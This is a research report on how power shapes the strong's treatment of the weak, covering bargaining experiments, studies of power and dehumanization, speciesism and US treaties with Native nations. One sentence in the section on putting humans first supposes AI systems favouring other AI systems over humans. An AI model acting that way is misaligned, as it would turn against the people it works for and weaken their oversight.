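Wolves kill sheep and cattle, and for centuries governments paid people to kill wolves. Hunters wiped them out in Britain and, by the middle of the twentieth century, in nearly all of the United States outside Alaska. The wolves' power to hurt people didn't protect them, because they couldn't offer to leave livestock alone in return for being left alone. It only gave people more to gain by getting rid of them. In 1995 the American government began bringing wolves back to Yellowstone National Park. They were as dangerous to livestock as ever,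 but many Americans now wanted them there.

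## Experiments that vary the weaker party's power or its beliefs

A cow can't refuse what a farmer offers, so the treatment of animals doesn't show how much a right to refuse would protect them. Researchers can give this right to some people and not others, which changes p and C in the choice rule and little else.

### Offers with and without a right to refuse

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a stranger, the responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a selfish proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible. In the *dictator game*, the recipient cannot refuse and gets whatever the first player decides to give.

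Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the money and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled dictator game experiments and found that dictators gave away about 28% on average. More than a third of them gave nothing, while about one in six gave half. These averages come from different experiments, but Robert Forsythe and colleagues ran both games side by side in *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments* (1994) and found a wider gap. Proposers offered close to half, and dictators gave a little over a fifth.

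The rejections are evidence against Thompson's assumption that people punish a theft only when they gain by it. Responders who reject an offer give up money to punish a stranger they will probably never deal with again. The weak may therefore be more dangerous to exploit than if they acted only in their own interest.

However, responders lose little by turning down $2. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran the game in poor villages in north-east India for sums worth up to about 1,600 hours of work. Rejections almost disappeared at the highest stakes, even though the proposers offered small shares, which suggests that the right to refuse does little for people who can't afford to use it.

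Even a selfish proposer can have reason to offer 40%. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, point out that responders almost always accept offers of 40% to 50% and usually reject those below 20%. Suppose, using invented figures, that responders accept 45% of offers of 20 out of 100 and 95% of offers of 40. A proposer would then earn an average of 0.45 × 80 = 36 from the lower offer and 0.95 × 60 = 57 from the higher one, so a selfish proposer who knew this would offer 40 rather than 20. But fear of refusal doesn't explain every offer. When Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in small-scale societies on several continents, proposers in most of them offered more than the amount that would have earned them the most, though some may just have been cautious.

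Generosity and fear don't simply add together, so we can't subtract one average from the other and conclude that generosity accounts for 28 points of the typical offer and fear for the other 12. Suppose one person gives 50 in both games, and another gives nothing as a dictator but offers 40 as a proposer. The averages are 25 and 45, so subtracting would attribute 20 points to fear, but fear accounts for all of the second person's offer and none of the first's. The dictator results are similarly spread out, with many people giving nothing and many giving half. The right to refuse matters most when the stronger player would otherwise give nothing.

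The dictator game is also an imperfect measure of generosity, because dictators can only give money or keep it. Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann rechecked Engel's analysis in 2014 and confirmed most of its results, but found that people give substantially less if they can also take. In an experiment by the economist John List, around 70% of dictators gave something in the standard game. When they could also take up to $5 from the other player, only about 10% gave anything, and on average dictators took about $2.50.

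List then had both players earn their money by working first. Nearly two-thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took, although the stranger they were paired with could not stop them or punish them afterwards. This bears on Barnett's question about why the strong don't rob pensioners. These dictators seem to have respected a norm about property more than they cared about the stranger's welfare, since they gave nothing either. Norms about property can also favour the strong. According to Güth and Kocher, proposers who had bought their role at auction offered only about a third of the money.

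### A little power and none at all

Ramzi Suleiman's *Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game* (1996) introduced a way to test cases between the ultimatum game and the dictator game. When a responder refuses an offer, both players' shares are multiplied by a number δ between 0 and 1. If δ is 0, refusing destroys everything, as in the ultimatum game, and if δ is 1, refusing changes nothing, so the responder is as powerless as the recipient in the dictator game. If δ is 0.9 and a proposer keeps 80 and offers 20, a refusal leaves the proposer with 72 and the responder with 18. The responder therefore has to give up 2 to reduce the proposer's share by only 8.

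Standard game theory predicts that changing δ should make no difference as long as it stays below 1, because accepting always pays the responder more than refusing. But Suleiman found that both the offers and each side's beliefs about the other changed with δ.

In *Less power or powerless?* (2008), Michel Handgraaf and colleagues used a modified ultimatum game to compare recipients who had little power with recipients who had none. Allocators offered less as the balance of power moved in their favour, but offered more again when the recipient had no power at all.

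Fear of refusal can't explain that rise. In the choice rule, C is what a refusal would cost the allocator, or (1 − δ) times the share they keep. C shrinks as δ rises and reaches zero when δ is 1, so an allocator who cared only about money should make their lowest offer to a powerless recipient. The care weight w, or something that works like it, must therefore have gone up. Handgraaf and colleagues found that allocators felt more social responsibility when facing a powerless recipient, and this feeling statistically accounted for the higher offers.

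There are at least two plausible reasons for this. One is that a recipient who can refuse, even if refusal costs the allocator little, is an opponent in a negotiation, where a low offer is an ordinary move. If the recipient can do nothing, the allocator is just deciding how much a stranger will get. The other reason is blame, because the allocator alone is responsible for what a powerless person receives, whereas someone who accepts a poor offer has in some sense agreed to it. An older experiment by Leonard Berkowitz and Louise Daniels, *Responsibility and Dependency* (1963), also suggests that dependence can motivate people to help. Students worked harder at making paper boxes when they were told that another student's chance of a prize depended on their output, even if that student wouldn't find out about it until much later.

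If the result is right, a small amount of power could be worse for the weak than none, because it makes them look like opponents without being enough to deter exploitation. The recipients in *Less power or powerless?* didn't expect this. They preferred more power to less, and especially wanted to avoid having none. Their preference may still have been wise, because allocators can differ in how responsible they feel, and a recipient who has given up the right to refuse can't get it back after meeting a selfish one.

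A more recent experiment found no such rise. Gordon and Puurtinen (2025), in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, put 256 students in Finland into groups with one proposer and three responders. In each round the proposer divided 100 points and had to give each responder at least 10. Responders could then pay into a common pot, and the more they paid in total, the likelier the proposer was to lose everything he had kept that round. Responders didn't get back what they paid in, so each had a reason to let the others pay. The researchers varied how much responders had to pay for a good chance of success, and in one condition responders couldn't act at all.

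| How easily responders could punish | Successful punishments, as a share of opportunities | Average points given to the three responders together |
|---|---|---|
| Easily | 38% | 65.8 |
| With moderate effort | 16% | 62.6 |
| Only if nearly all paid the maximum | 2% | 52.4 |
| Not at all | None possible | 51.2 |

Proposers gave noticeably more when punishment was easy, and they did so as soon as they learned the rules. Before anyone had heard about punishment, offers didn't differ significantly between conditions. In the next round, proposers who could easily be punished gave responders 67 points on average, and those who couldn't be punished gave 49. An equal division would have given responders 75. Later punishments made no measurable difference to offers. The threat of punishment seems to have raised the offers, so counting how often the weak retaliate would understate how much their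 power protects them.

Responders who could punish only with great difficulty did about as badly as those who couldn't punish at all. This is weak evidence against the idea that a responder's helplessness makes proposers feel responsible. Each of these two conditions had only 16 groups, and a rough calculation from the averages and their spread shows that the data are compatible with a true rise of about ten points. The design also differed from Handgraaf's. Dividing points among three people over 20 rounds may make a proposer feel less responsible for any one of them, and the guaranteed 10 points may have made some proposers feel less guilty.

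Responders who found it hard to punish came to tolerate smaller offers as the game went on, which fits Emerson's account of how dependent people reduce the pain of obeying.

The weak can also try to make their threats more believable. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed that someone who visibly gives up the freedom to accept a bad offer may force the other side to make a better one. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) tested this idea and found that responders did use such commitments, though less than theory predicts. In the choice rule, a commitment raises p without making the weaker party stronger, but it works only if the other side loses something without a deal.

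### Groups with unequal power

Most of the relations the three explanations are meant to cover are between groups. Itesh Sachdev and Richard Bourhis studied such relations in *Social Categorization and Power Differentials in Group Relations* (1985). They used Henri Tajfel's method, in which researchers sort people into meaningless groups and ask them to divide rewards between anonymous members of their own group and the other. People usually favour their own group a little, although they have never met its members and gain nothing personally.

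Sachdev and Bourhis added power by giving each group 100%, 70%, 50%, 30% or no control over how the rewards would be divided. Members of groups with power discriminated against the other group, but members of groups with none hardly did. In *Power and Status Differentials in Minority and Majority Group Relations* (1991), they varied power together with the groups' status and size. Dominant groups discriminated much more than subordinate ones.

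This pattern matches what the Athenian envoys claimed at Melos, and it appeared even though the researchers had assigned power at random and the groups had no history or quarrel. But it doesn't show that the powerless were kinder. People with no control over the outcome gain nothing by trying to favour their own side, so they may just have stopped trying. Power may have allowed people to act on a preference that the powerful and the powerless shared, or it may have strengthened that preference.

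The results also limit what we can conclude from Handgraaf's experiment. A group with complete control over people as helpless as a recipient in the dictator game may still favour its own members. Responsibility for the helpless therefore seems to compete with loyalty to one's own group, which even a meaningless label can create.

Some of this loyalty comes from expecting to be repaid. *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (2014), by Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu, pooled experiments on cooperation. The bias towards one's own group was 0.42 standard deviations when the players' results depended on each other's choices, but only 0.19 in games like the dictator game, where nobody could return a favour. People favour their own group more when its members can reward them, which supports the view that exchange matters, but exchange doesn't explain the smaller bias that remains.

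### Shared beliefs

If meaningless labels can produce a bias, real disagreements might produce a much larger one. In *The Open and Closed Mind* (1960), the psychologist Milton Rokeach argued that much of what looks like racial prejudice is dislike of people whose beliefs seem different. He and his colleagues asked white students whether they could imagine being friends with people such as a white atheist or a black believer in God. The students' answers depended more on whether the person agreed with them than on the person's race.

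Rokeach and Louis Mezei then tested the idea on people who had met, in *Race and Shared Belief as Factors in Social Choice* (1966). Each participant joined a discussion with four strangers, two black and two white, who were secretly working for the researchers. One person of each race agreed with the participant and the other disagreed. Afterwards the participant chose two of the four to have coffee with. In another version, job applicants chose two of the four as workmates. If participants had chosen at random, about one in six would have picked the two who agreed with them. Many more than that did, and very few picked the two who shared their race.

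Harry Triandis objected in 1961 that friendship was too easy a test. When he asked about closer or more visible relations, such as living in the same neighbourhood, race mattered more than Rokeach's theory allowed. David Stein, Jane Hardyck and Brewster Smith partly reconciled the two sides in *Race and Belief: An Open and Shut Case* (1965). When white teenagers were given a detailed description of a black teenager's beliefs, they responded mainly to those beliefs, but race still affected their answers to questions such as whether to invite the person home. Without this information, they reacted strongly to race, apparently because they assumed that a black stranger would disagree with them.

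That assumption makes Rokeach's theory hard to apply outside the laboratory. A landlord who refuses to rent a flat to a black family has rarely asked about their religion. Even if his real objection is to beliefs he imagines they hold, the family can't protect itself by agreeing with him. Rokeach also said less about discrimination that law or social pressure upholds, which made up most of the serious racial discrimination in the United States when he was writing.

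Tajfel's method gives another reason to doubt that beliefs are the main cause. Michael Billig and Tajfel (1973) told some schoolboys that they had similar tastes to certain other boys, and put others into groups that they were told were random. The boys in random groups showed more favouritism than the boys who were told about similar tastes but not put into groups. So people can discriminate without disagreeing, although disagreement may make it worse.

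Later research has concentrated on politics. In *The Ideological-Conflict Hypothesis* (2014), Mark Brandt and colleagues reviewed evidence that liberals and conservatives are about equally intolerant of groups they see as on the other side. Earlier studies had mostly asked about groups that conservatives tend to dislike, which made intolerance look like a conservative trait. In *Predicting Ideological Prejudice* (2017), Brandt used a representative sample of 4,940 Americans to predict how strongly people's politics would be related to their dislike of particular groups. How liberal or conservative a group seemed predicted this better than its status did. That result explains why left and right dislike different groups, but not why some groups are unpopular with nearly everyone.

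Two studies looked more directly at whether people mistreat those they dislike. *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines*, by Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood (2015), asked Americans to choose between two students for a scholarship. About four in five party supporters chose the applicant from their own party. *The Limits of Partisan Prejudice*, by Yphtach Lelkes and Westwood (2017), found that people who strongly disliked the other party avoided its members and wanted better treatment for their own side, but were no more willing than others to harm opponents deliberately.

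In the choice rule, shared beliefs raise the care weight and disagreement lowers it, though perhaps not to zero. Shared beliefs can therefore help the weak indirectly, by making the strong like them. Most of the evidence comes from people choosing companions or handing out benefits. None of these experiments gave one side the power to ruin the other and then varied whether the two sides agreed.

### Students, small sums and observers

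Most of the people in these experiments were students playing for small sums. In the experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled, the median amount to divide was $10, and 64% of the results came mainly from students of economics or business. Neither fact seems to distort ultimatum offers much. The share offered fell by less than six percentage points from the smallest sum to the largest, which was nearly 18% of a country's yearly income per person, and there was no detectable difference between economics students and others. In the dictator game, Engel found that students gave less than older people, so experiments on students may understate how generous people are.

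Being watched by the experimenter is a bigger problem, because a dictator who has no reason to fear the recipient may still want to look decent to the researcher. When Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues arranged the game so that even they couldn't tell who had given what, giving fell by about half. In *Natural-Field Dictator Game Shows No Altruistic Giving* (2013), Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer ran the game at a Las Vegas bus stop. A man said he was late for the airport and handed someone $20 in casino chips while another stranger stood nearby. None of the people who didn't know they were in an experiment shared the chips, while those who knew gave about as much as dictators usually do.

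A much larger field experiment suggests the opposite. For *Civic Honesty around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels, post offices and other places in 40 countries. The employee who took the wallet could easily keep it, and the owner had little chance of finding out. Employees contacted the owner in 40% of cases when the wallet contained no money and in 51% when it contained about $13. In the three countries where the researchers also tried about $94, the rate rose to 72%. More money made keeping the wallet more tempting, but it also increased the harm to the owner and the feeling that keeping it would be theft.

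Some of the wallets contained a key, which let the researchers partly separate concern for the owner from wanting to avoid feeling like a thief. A key is useful only to its owner, and including one raised the rate at which employees contacted the owner by about nine percentage points. The person who handed in the wallet could have come back to ask about it whether or not it held a key, so worry about that is unlikely to explain the increase. The extra calls are therefore good evidence that some people care about strangers who have no power over them. Each call took only a few minutes, so the calls don't show what the same people would do if helping the owner meant giving up something they badly wanted.

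## Does holding power change what people value?

The choice rule has separate terms for what the weaker party can do and for how much the stronger party cares. But if gaining power makes people care less, the view that power decides how the weak are treated and the view that values decide it can both be right about the same case. The best-known claim of this kind comes from the historian Lord Acton, who wrote in an 1887 letter that power "tends to corrupt". Fast (2012) sums up a version common among psychologists, in which power makes people feel entitled and keener to pursue rewards, while people without power tend to hold back. On this account, gaining power leads people to act more selfishly and makes them more inclined to denigrate or harm others.

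Lyndon Johnson's biographer Robert Caro thinks power reveals what a person wanted all along. A rising politician has to hide any aims that would lose him support, but he can stop once he is in charge.

If Acton is right, the care weight w falls as a person gains power. If Caro is right, w was always low, and the person behaved well only for fear of sanctions. Researchers can try to tell these explanations apart by giving power to people at random. If power corrupts, those people should on average care less about others than a comparison group does. If power only reveals the values people already had, its effect should depend on those values, and people who cared about others before should still do so.

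Powerful people could also be callous because callous people are more likely to seek power. In *Revisiting the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2007), Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland advertised for volunteers in much the same words as the 1971 study in which students played guards and prisoners. People who answered an advertisement that mentioned prison life scored higher on aggression and lower on empathy than those who answered one that didn't. A survey of real guards or presidents therefore can't show whether power changed them.

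### Thinking of an animal as food

Experiments suggest that using animals for food can itself lower people's opinion of them, which the comparison of dogs and pigs couldn't show. Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (*Don't Mind Meat?*, 2012) asked Australian students to rate 32 animals on mental capacities such as fear, memory and planning. The students gave lower ratings to the animals they were more willing to eat (a correlation of −0.42 across the animals).

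That result could also mean that people choose to eat animals they already think little of, so the researchers then showed 66 meat eaters pictures of a cow and a sheep. A caption said that one animal would move to another paddock and the other would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets. On a scale from 1 to 7, the meat eaters rated the mental capacities of the grazing animal at 4.30 on average and those of the animal going to slaughter at 4.08.

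In the last experiment, 120 students rated either a cow or a sheep. Later they wrote an essay about how meat gets to the supermarket, with a plate of roast meat and a bowl of apples in front of them. Some expected to taste the meat and others the apples. While the experimenter fetched cutlery, each student rated the animal they hadn't rated before. Ratings fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among students expecting to eat meat, but only from 4.40 to 4.38 among those expecting to eat an apple. Both groups had just written about where meat comes from, so the difference seems to come from expecting to eat meat. The students whose ratings fell most also reported slightly less negative emotion, which would be expected if thinking less of the animal made them more comfortable.

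Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the first two experiments with 959 American meat eaters and found a correlation of −0.45 and a drop in mind ratings from 4.81 to 4.66. Participants rated the animal going to slaughter second in both the original and the replication, so they might just give lower ratings the second time. The students who expected an apple are evidence against this, because they also rated two animals. But Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the roast meat, so the best evidence that people have a motive for denying minds still comes from one group of students.

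A drop of 0.15 points is also small. Suppose a person would gain 40 by killing an animal, the harm is 200 and her care weight is 0.25, with no sanction and nothing to gain from keeping it alive. Then wH is 50, which exceeds her gain, so she spares it. Either her care weight or her estimate of the harm would have to fall by a fifth to change her decision, so a slightly lower opinion of the animal would change only a close decision. Bastian and colleagues suggest that such effects build up over a lifetime, and that butchers and farmers may come to see animals as fairly mindless. That is plausible, but an experiment lasting an hour or so can't test it.

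Beliefs about animals' minds also explain little about who eats meat. When Jacobs and colleagues compared people with each other, rather than comparing animals, those who thought animals had more of a mind were barely less willing to eat them (a correlation of −0.06).

Eating meat may affect moral concern more directly. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave people either dried beef or dried nuts to eat. Those who ate the beef rated a cow's moral status lower and felt less obligation to show concern for animals in general.

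### Clever pigs

*When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less* (Piazza and Loughnan, 2016) found that people can accept facts about an animal's intelligence and then ignore them when making these judgments. Piazza and Loughnan asked 59 Americans to imagine that scientists on another planet had discovered an animal called the trablan and were thinking of hunting it for food. When trablans were described as intelligent, 94% voted against hunting them, compared with 61% when they were described as unintelligent.

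The researchers then gave pork eaters in Britain a description of pigs, tapirs or trablans that presented the animals as either clever or stupid compared with dogs. In every version, people farmed the animals for meat. People in the West ate the pigs, people in Asia and South America ate the tapirs, and settlers on the distant planet ate the trablans. Participants gave tapirs and trablans higher moral standing when they were described as clever, but the description made no difference to the moral standing they gave pigs. They had understood it, since they rated the clever pigs about as intelligent as the clever tapirs. In a preliminary study where all the animals were clever, the average moral standing was 49 out of 100 for pigs and 78 for tapirs.

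Part of this may have a more innocent explanation. British people already have opinions about pigs but know almost nothing about tapirs, so one new fact should change their view of tapirs more. This explanation fits less well with another of Piazza and Loughnan's experiments, which was only about pigs. People expected someone else to become much more concerned about pigs after learning about their intelligence, but their own concern stayed low when they learned the same thing.

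Bastian's students gave lower estimates of what an animal could feel or understand, which reduces H in the choice rule, the harm they think they are doing. Piazza and Loughnan's participants accepted that pigs had good minds but gave those minds little weight, which is closer to a low w. Both responses reduce wH and so make taking easier.

None of these experiments varied power. The students about to eat an apple had as much power over cows as those about to eat beef. The results therefore support the claim that people think less of those they are about to benefit from harming, which is narrower than Acton's claim. Power matters here because people couldn't do the harm without it.

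### Putting humans first

*Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies with 2,217 participants, in which most people gave humans priority even over animals described as equally or more mentally capable. Low opinions of animals' minds therefore can't fully explain why people put humans first. Participants also thought that mental capacity mattered more for an animal's moral standing than for a human's.

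Many participants in these studies thought that all individuals should favour their own species, so a chimpanzee should put chimpanzees first. Others leaned towards thinking that humans are worth more, whoever is judging. People who think everyone should favour their own kind have little ground to complain if AI systems put other AI systems ahead of humans.

Children favour humans much less strongly than adults do. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) told 207 American children aged five to nine, and 222 adults, that two boats were sinking and they could save only one. Almost all the adults saved one human over even 100 dogs or pigs. But 71% of the children saved 100 dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a human's. Most also saved ten pigs over one human. A separate group of children gave similar answers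 when asked what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do, so the first group wasn't just saving the animals they liked. Other researchers have since put such dilemmas to language models.

Wilks and colleagues conclude that people probably learn to see humans as far more important than animals, perhaps by noticing how adults use animals. That would fit the experiments on meat, but children differ from adults in many other ways. They hear more stories about talking animals, and they know less about what a human death means to a family. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Becoming speciesist* that children may also care less than adults about differences in cognitive capacity, whatever the species. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Wilks and colleagues suggest studying children who grow up around the practical use of animals, for example on farms.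 If using animals is the cause, those children should start putting humans first at a younger age than other children do.

### Power over people

*Power leads us to dehumanise others* (Jarrett, 2010) describes three studies in which the psychologists Joris Lammers and Diederik Stapel tested whether power makes people see others as less than human. In one, 102 students read about a poor, made-up country called Aurelia, and those who generally felt more powerful were more likely to rate its people as childish and uncivilized. This was only a correlation, so in another study Lammers and Stapel asked some students to write about a time when they had power over somebody, and others about a trip to the supermarket. The students who had written about power were more willing to move people out of Aurelia's slums by force, and they also rated Aurelians as less human.

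In the last study, 50 students played a senior surgeon, a junior surgeon or a nurse and chose a treatment for an imaginary patient. Students in more senior roles more often chose a treatment that was more painful but more effective. Those who played the senior surgeon also rated the patient as more passive and less sensitive.

In both experiments, the decision statistically accounted for much of the link between power and dehumanization. This looks like the pattern with meat, in which people lower their opinion of a victim to feel better about a harmful choice. But students who already thought little of Aurelians would also have been more willing to evict them, and the statistics don't show whether the low opinion or the decision came first. Lammers and Stapel thought that dehumanization could be useful, since a surgeon overwhelmed by a patient's pain might avoid an operation the patient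 needs.

A year later, investigators found that Stapel had been making up data for years. Levelt (2013), who chaired one of the investigating committees, counted 55 fraudulent papers among Stapel's 137 publications and found serious evidence of fraud in another ten. The Levelt Committee examined the dehumanization paper and did not list it as fraudulent, but it did list another paper by Lammers and Stapel, about racism in legal decisions. Callaway reports in *Massive Fraud Uncovered in Work by Social Psychologist* that Lammers said he had worked independently of Stapel and collected all his doctoral data himself. The dehumanization result may well be honest, but the study was small and could still be unreliable.

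Jason Gwinn, Charles Judd and Bernadette Park ran a separate test in which they gave some participants power over others. CU Boulder's *More power leads to more dehumanization, says CU-Boulder study* (2013) presents the result as support for the theory. But Gwinn said they didn't know whose perception had changed. The powerful participants might have started to see their subordinates as less human, or the subordinates might have started to see the powerful as more human. Only the first would be evidence that power corrupts. Comparing both groups with people who had equal power could show which happened.

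### What people were like beforehand

The allocators in Handgraaf's experiment offered more to recipients who had no power, which suggests that power doesn't always make people more selfish. Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh proposed in *Relationship Orientation as a Moderator of the Effects of Social Power* (2001) that power brings different goals to mind in different people. They used a questionnaire to find students with a communal orientation, who respond to other people's needs, and students with an exchange orientation, who keep track of what each side owes the other.

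In one of their experiments, students sat in a professor's office, in either the professor's chair or a visitor's chair, and divided tasks of different lengths between themselves and another student who had not arrived yet. In the professor's chair, communal students took on more of the work, while the others left more of it to the absent student.

Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found something similar in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012). They measured students' moral identity, which is how important it is to a person to be fair, caring and honest. Some students then wrote about a time when they had power, and others about an ordinary day. Each could take 0 to 10 points from a shared pool, which would run out if people took too much. The figures below are approximate.

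| What the student wrote about | Strong moral identity | Weak moral identity |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | 6.5 points | 6.5 points |
| Having power | 5.5 points | 7.5 points |

The average of each row is 6.5 points, so a researcher who hadn't measured moral identity would have concluded that power had no effect. Power's effect depended on moral identity, roughly as Caro would expect, but his explanation that power reveals values by removing the threat of punishment doesn't quite fit, because nobody could punish a greedy student in either group. Remembering power seems to have made the students act more on values they already had. If so, putting kind people in charge would help the weak more than Caro's view implies, because power would make those people even kinder.

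Status may also matter. In the experiment Fast reports, participants chose tasks for a partner to perform, some of them humiliating, such as barking like a dog. Those who had power in a role that others looked down on chose the most demeaning tasks, while those who had both power and respect chose much less demeaning ones.

*Social dominance orientation*, a general preference for some groups to stand above others, bears directly on how people treat the weak. Felicia Pratto, Jim Sidanius and colleagues introduced a scale to measure it in 1994. People who score high on it agree, for example, that some groups are simply inferior, and they tend to be more prejudiced against ethnic minorities.

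Social dominance orientation also links the treatment of animals to the treatment of people. *Social Dominance Orientation Connects Prejudicial Human–Human and Human–Animal Relations* (Dhont et al., 2014) found that people with more ethnic prejudice tend to be more speciesist, and that social dominance orientation accounts for most of the overlap. *The moral standing of animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2019) concluded that speciesism and other prejudices may have similar causes. Its measure of speciesism predicted how much time and money people gave to help animals and what food they chose. Some people seem to care less about the weak in general, both human and animal.

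These correlations can't show where the preference for hierarchy comes from, but it may come partly from a person's position. In *Does Social Dominance Generate Prejudice?* (2003), Serge Guimond and colleagues randomly assigned students to a dominant or a subordinate position. Those in the dominant position scored higher on social dominance orientation and were more prejudiced. Power changed what they said they valued, as Acton would expect. But the students answered the questionnaire only a few minutes later, so the study doesn't show that the change lasts, and people in a dominant position may simply find it convenient to approve of hierarchy.

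### Which results have held up

Many of these experiments try to make people feel powerful by asking them to remember having power. Charles Ebersole and colleagues tested that method in *Many Labs 3* (2016), which repeated ten psychology experiments at 20 universities and online. In one, first run by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, people wrote about having power over someone or someone having power over them, then judged whether a colleague would notice the sarcasm in an email. In the original, those who had written about having power were worse at seeing the email from the colleague's side. In the repeat, with about 3,000 participants, the difference practically disappeared.

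Research on standing in expansive postures has a similar record. In a 2010 experiment with 42 people, these "power poses" appeared to make people take more risks and to change their hormone levels. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people in 2015. The poses made people say they felt more powerful but had no detectable effect on risk-taking or hormones. Dana Carney, who had led the original study, said in 2016 that she no longer believed the effect was real.

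Neither replication measured how much people cared about anyone, so they don't directly refute Lammers and Stapel or DeCelles and colleagues. But they show that researchers can make people feel powerful without changing much else. The evidence that power reveals character deserves at least as much caution as the evidence that it corrupts, because it depends on power affecting two kinds of people differently. Researchers need many more participants to detect that difference reliably than to detect an average effect. DeCelles and colleagues had 102 students in their experiment. They found a similar pattern in a survey of 173 working adults, but a survey can't show that power caused it.

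The best-supported findings are about values and self-interest rather than feelings of power. Studies with large samples show that people tend to credit animals with less of a mind when those animals are used for food, and that people give priority to humans over other animals. Many studies have also found that social dominance orientation correlates with prejudice. It is still uncertain whether briefly having power makes an ordinary person care less about others.

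Experiments that give people control over others are closer to the kind of power this report is about. In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), David Kipnis had business students manage workers they couldn't see. Some managers could change the workers' pay or fire them, while others could only try to persuade them. Kipnis invented the workers and showed every manager the same output, but the managers with more power thought less of the work and were less interested in meeting the people who did it. They also tended to attribute the workers' effort to their own control. The experiment was small, but Kipnis assigned power at random, so differences in the managers' character are unlikely to explain the result.

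Samuel Bendahan and colleagues used larger groups and real money in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015). Leaders decided how much they and their followers would earn, and could raise their own pay by making the group as a whole poorer. Leaders with more followers and more options did this more often. That alone doesn't show that they cared less, because a leader with more followers also had more to gain by exploiting them. But the researchers had also measured the leaders' honesty beforehand, and in a second study they tracked leaders' decisions over time. Honest leaders behaved better at first, but power affected them too as the game went on. Their values may have changed, or they may have learned that nobody would stop them.

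## Conquest and treaties between unequal groups

Unlike the experiments, some historical relations between unequal groups lasted for generations, and the balance of power shifted during that time. The United States made agreements with Native American nations from the 1780s until the early twentieth century, while its population grew from about 4 million to more than 90 million. If power determines how the strong treat the weak, the terms for Native American nations should have worsened as the gap in power widened.

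### When settlers bought land and when they fought

In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) applied economists' theory of why most lawsuits settle to war over land. A trial costs both sides money, so if they expect roughly the same verdict, both can do better by settling beforehand. Similarly, a raid is more likely when fighting is easier, and a purchase is more likely when negotiating is easier, for example where a tribe has clear rights that its neighbours recognize (The American Conservative gives a short summary).

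In this invented example, a piece of land is worth 100 both to settlers and to the nation living on it. Both sides think the settlers have a 70% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 70 − 20 = 50 to the settlers, so they would pay up to 50 for the land. War is worth 30 − 20 = 10 to the nation, so it would accept anything above 10. The table shows the results with other numbers.

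| Situation | Most the settlers would pay | Least the nation would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 10 | Sale |
| An army fights for the settlers at no cost to them | 30 | 10 | Sale at a lower price |
| Same, but the nation thinks it would win 60% of the time | 30 | 40 | War |
| Settlers pay for the war, but both sides expect them to win 90% of the time | 30 | 0 | Sale, perhaps for almost nothing |

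An army that costs the settlers nothing doesn't cause a war by itself in this example, but it means a smaller disagreement about who would win can lead to one. In the third row, the two sides could still have agreed on a price between 40 and 50 if the settlers had paid for their own war. The last row shows that a wider power gap can keep the peace but leave the weaker side much worse off.

Anderson and McChesney thought the standing army explained much of the history. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes a New York Times column in which John Tierney summarized their counts. In each decade from 1790 to 1840, the United States signed far more treaties with Native American nations than it fought battles with them. Over the next three decades there were more battles than treaties, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties ceased. Before the Mexican War of the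 1840s, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. Afterwards they could lobby Washington to send soldiers. In a passage quoted by Consortium News, Anderson and McChesney add that professional soldiers gain personally from war even when the population as a whole loses.

The counts fit the theory, but they also fit several other explanations. Federal troops had already fought large wars against Native nations in Ohio in the 1790s and Florida in the 1830s. Local forces could also be brutal without the regular army. In the 1850s, California's militias and armed settlers killed thousands of Native people. But Congress later repaid much of the roughly $1.5 million the state spent on militia expeditions, which supports the broader claim that people fight more readily when someone else pays.

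Treaties are also a poor measure of peace. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed away their nation's land in the Southeast, against the wishes of its elected chief and most of its people. Soldiers later rounded up those who wouldn't leave, and about 4,000 Cherokee died as a result of the removal. In a count of battles and treaties, this appears only as a treaty. The count is also of little use after 1871, when Congress ended treaty-making with tribes.

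### How the terms changed

Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020) argue in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* that settlers often combined raiding with trading, using violence to get land at a lower price. In their model, settlers first choose how much violence to use, and the Indigenous nation chooses how much to resist. Violence includes threats, as well as settling in ways that drive away game and spread disease. The settlers then offer compensation for the land, and if the nation refuses, the two sides go to war. In the model, settlers use violence to reduce what they must pay, and outside activists who make resistance easier reduce the violence and raise the price.

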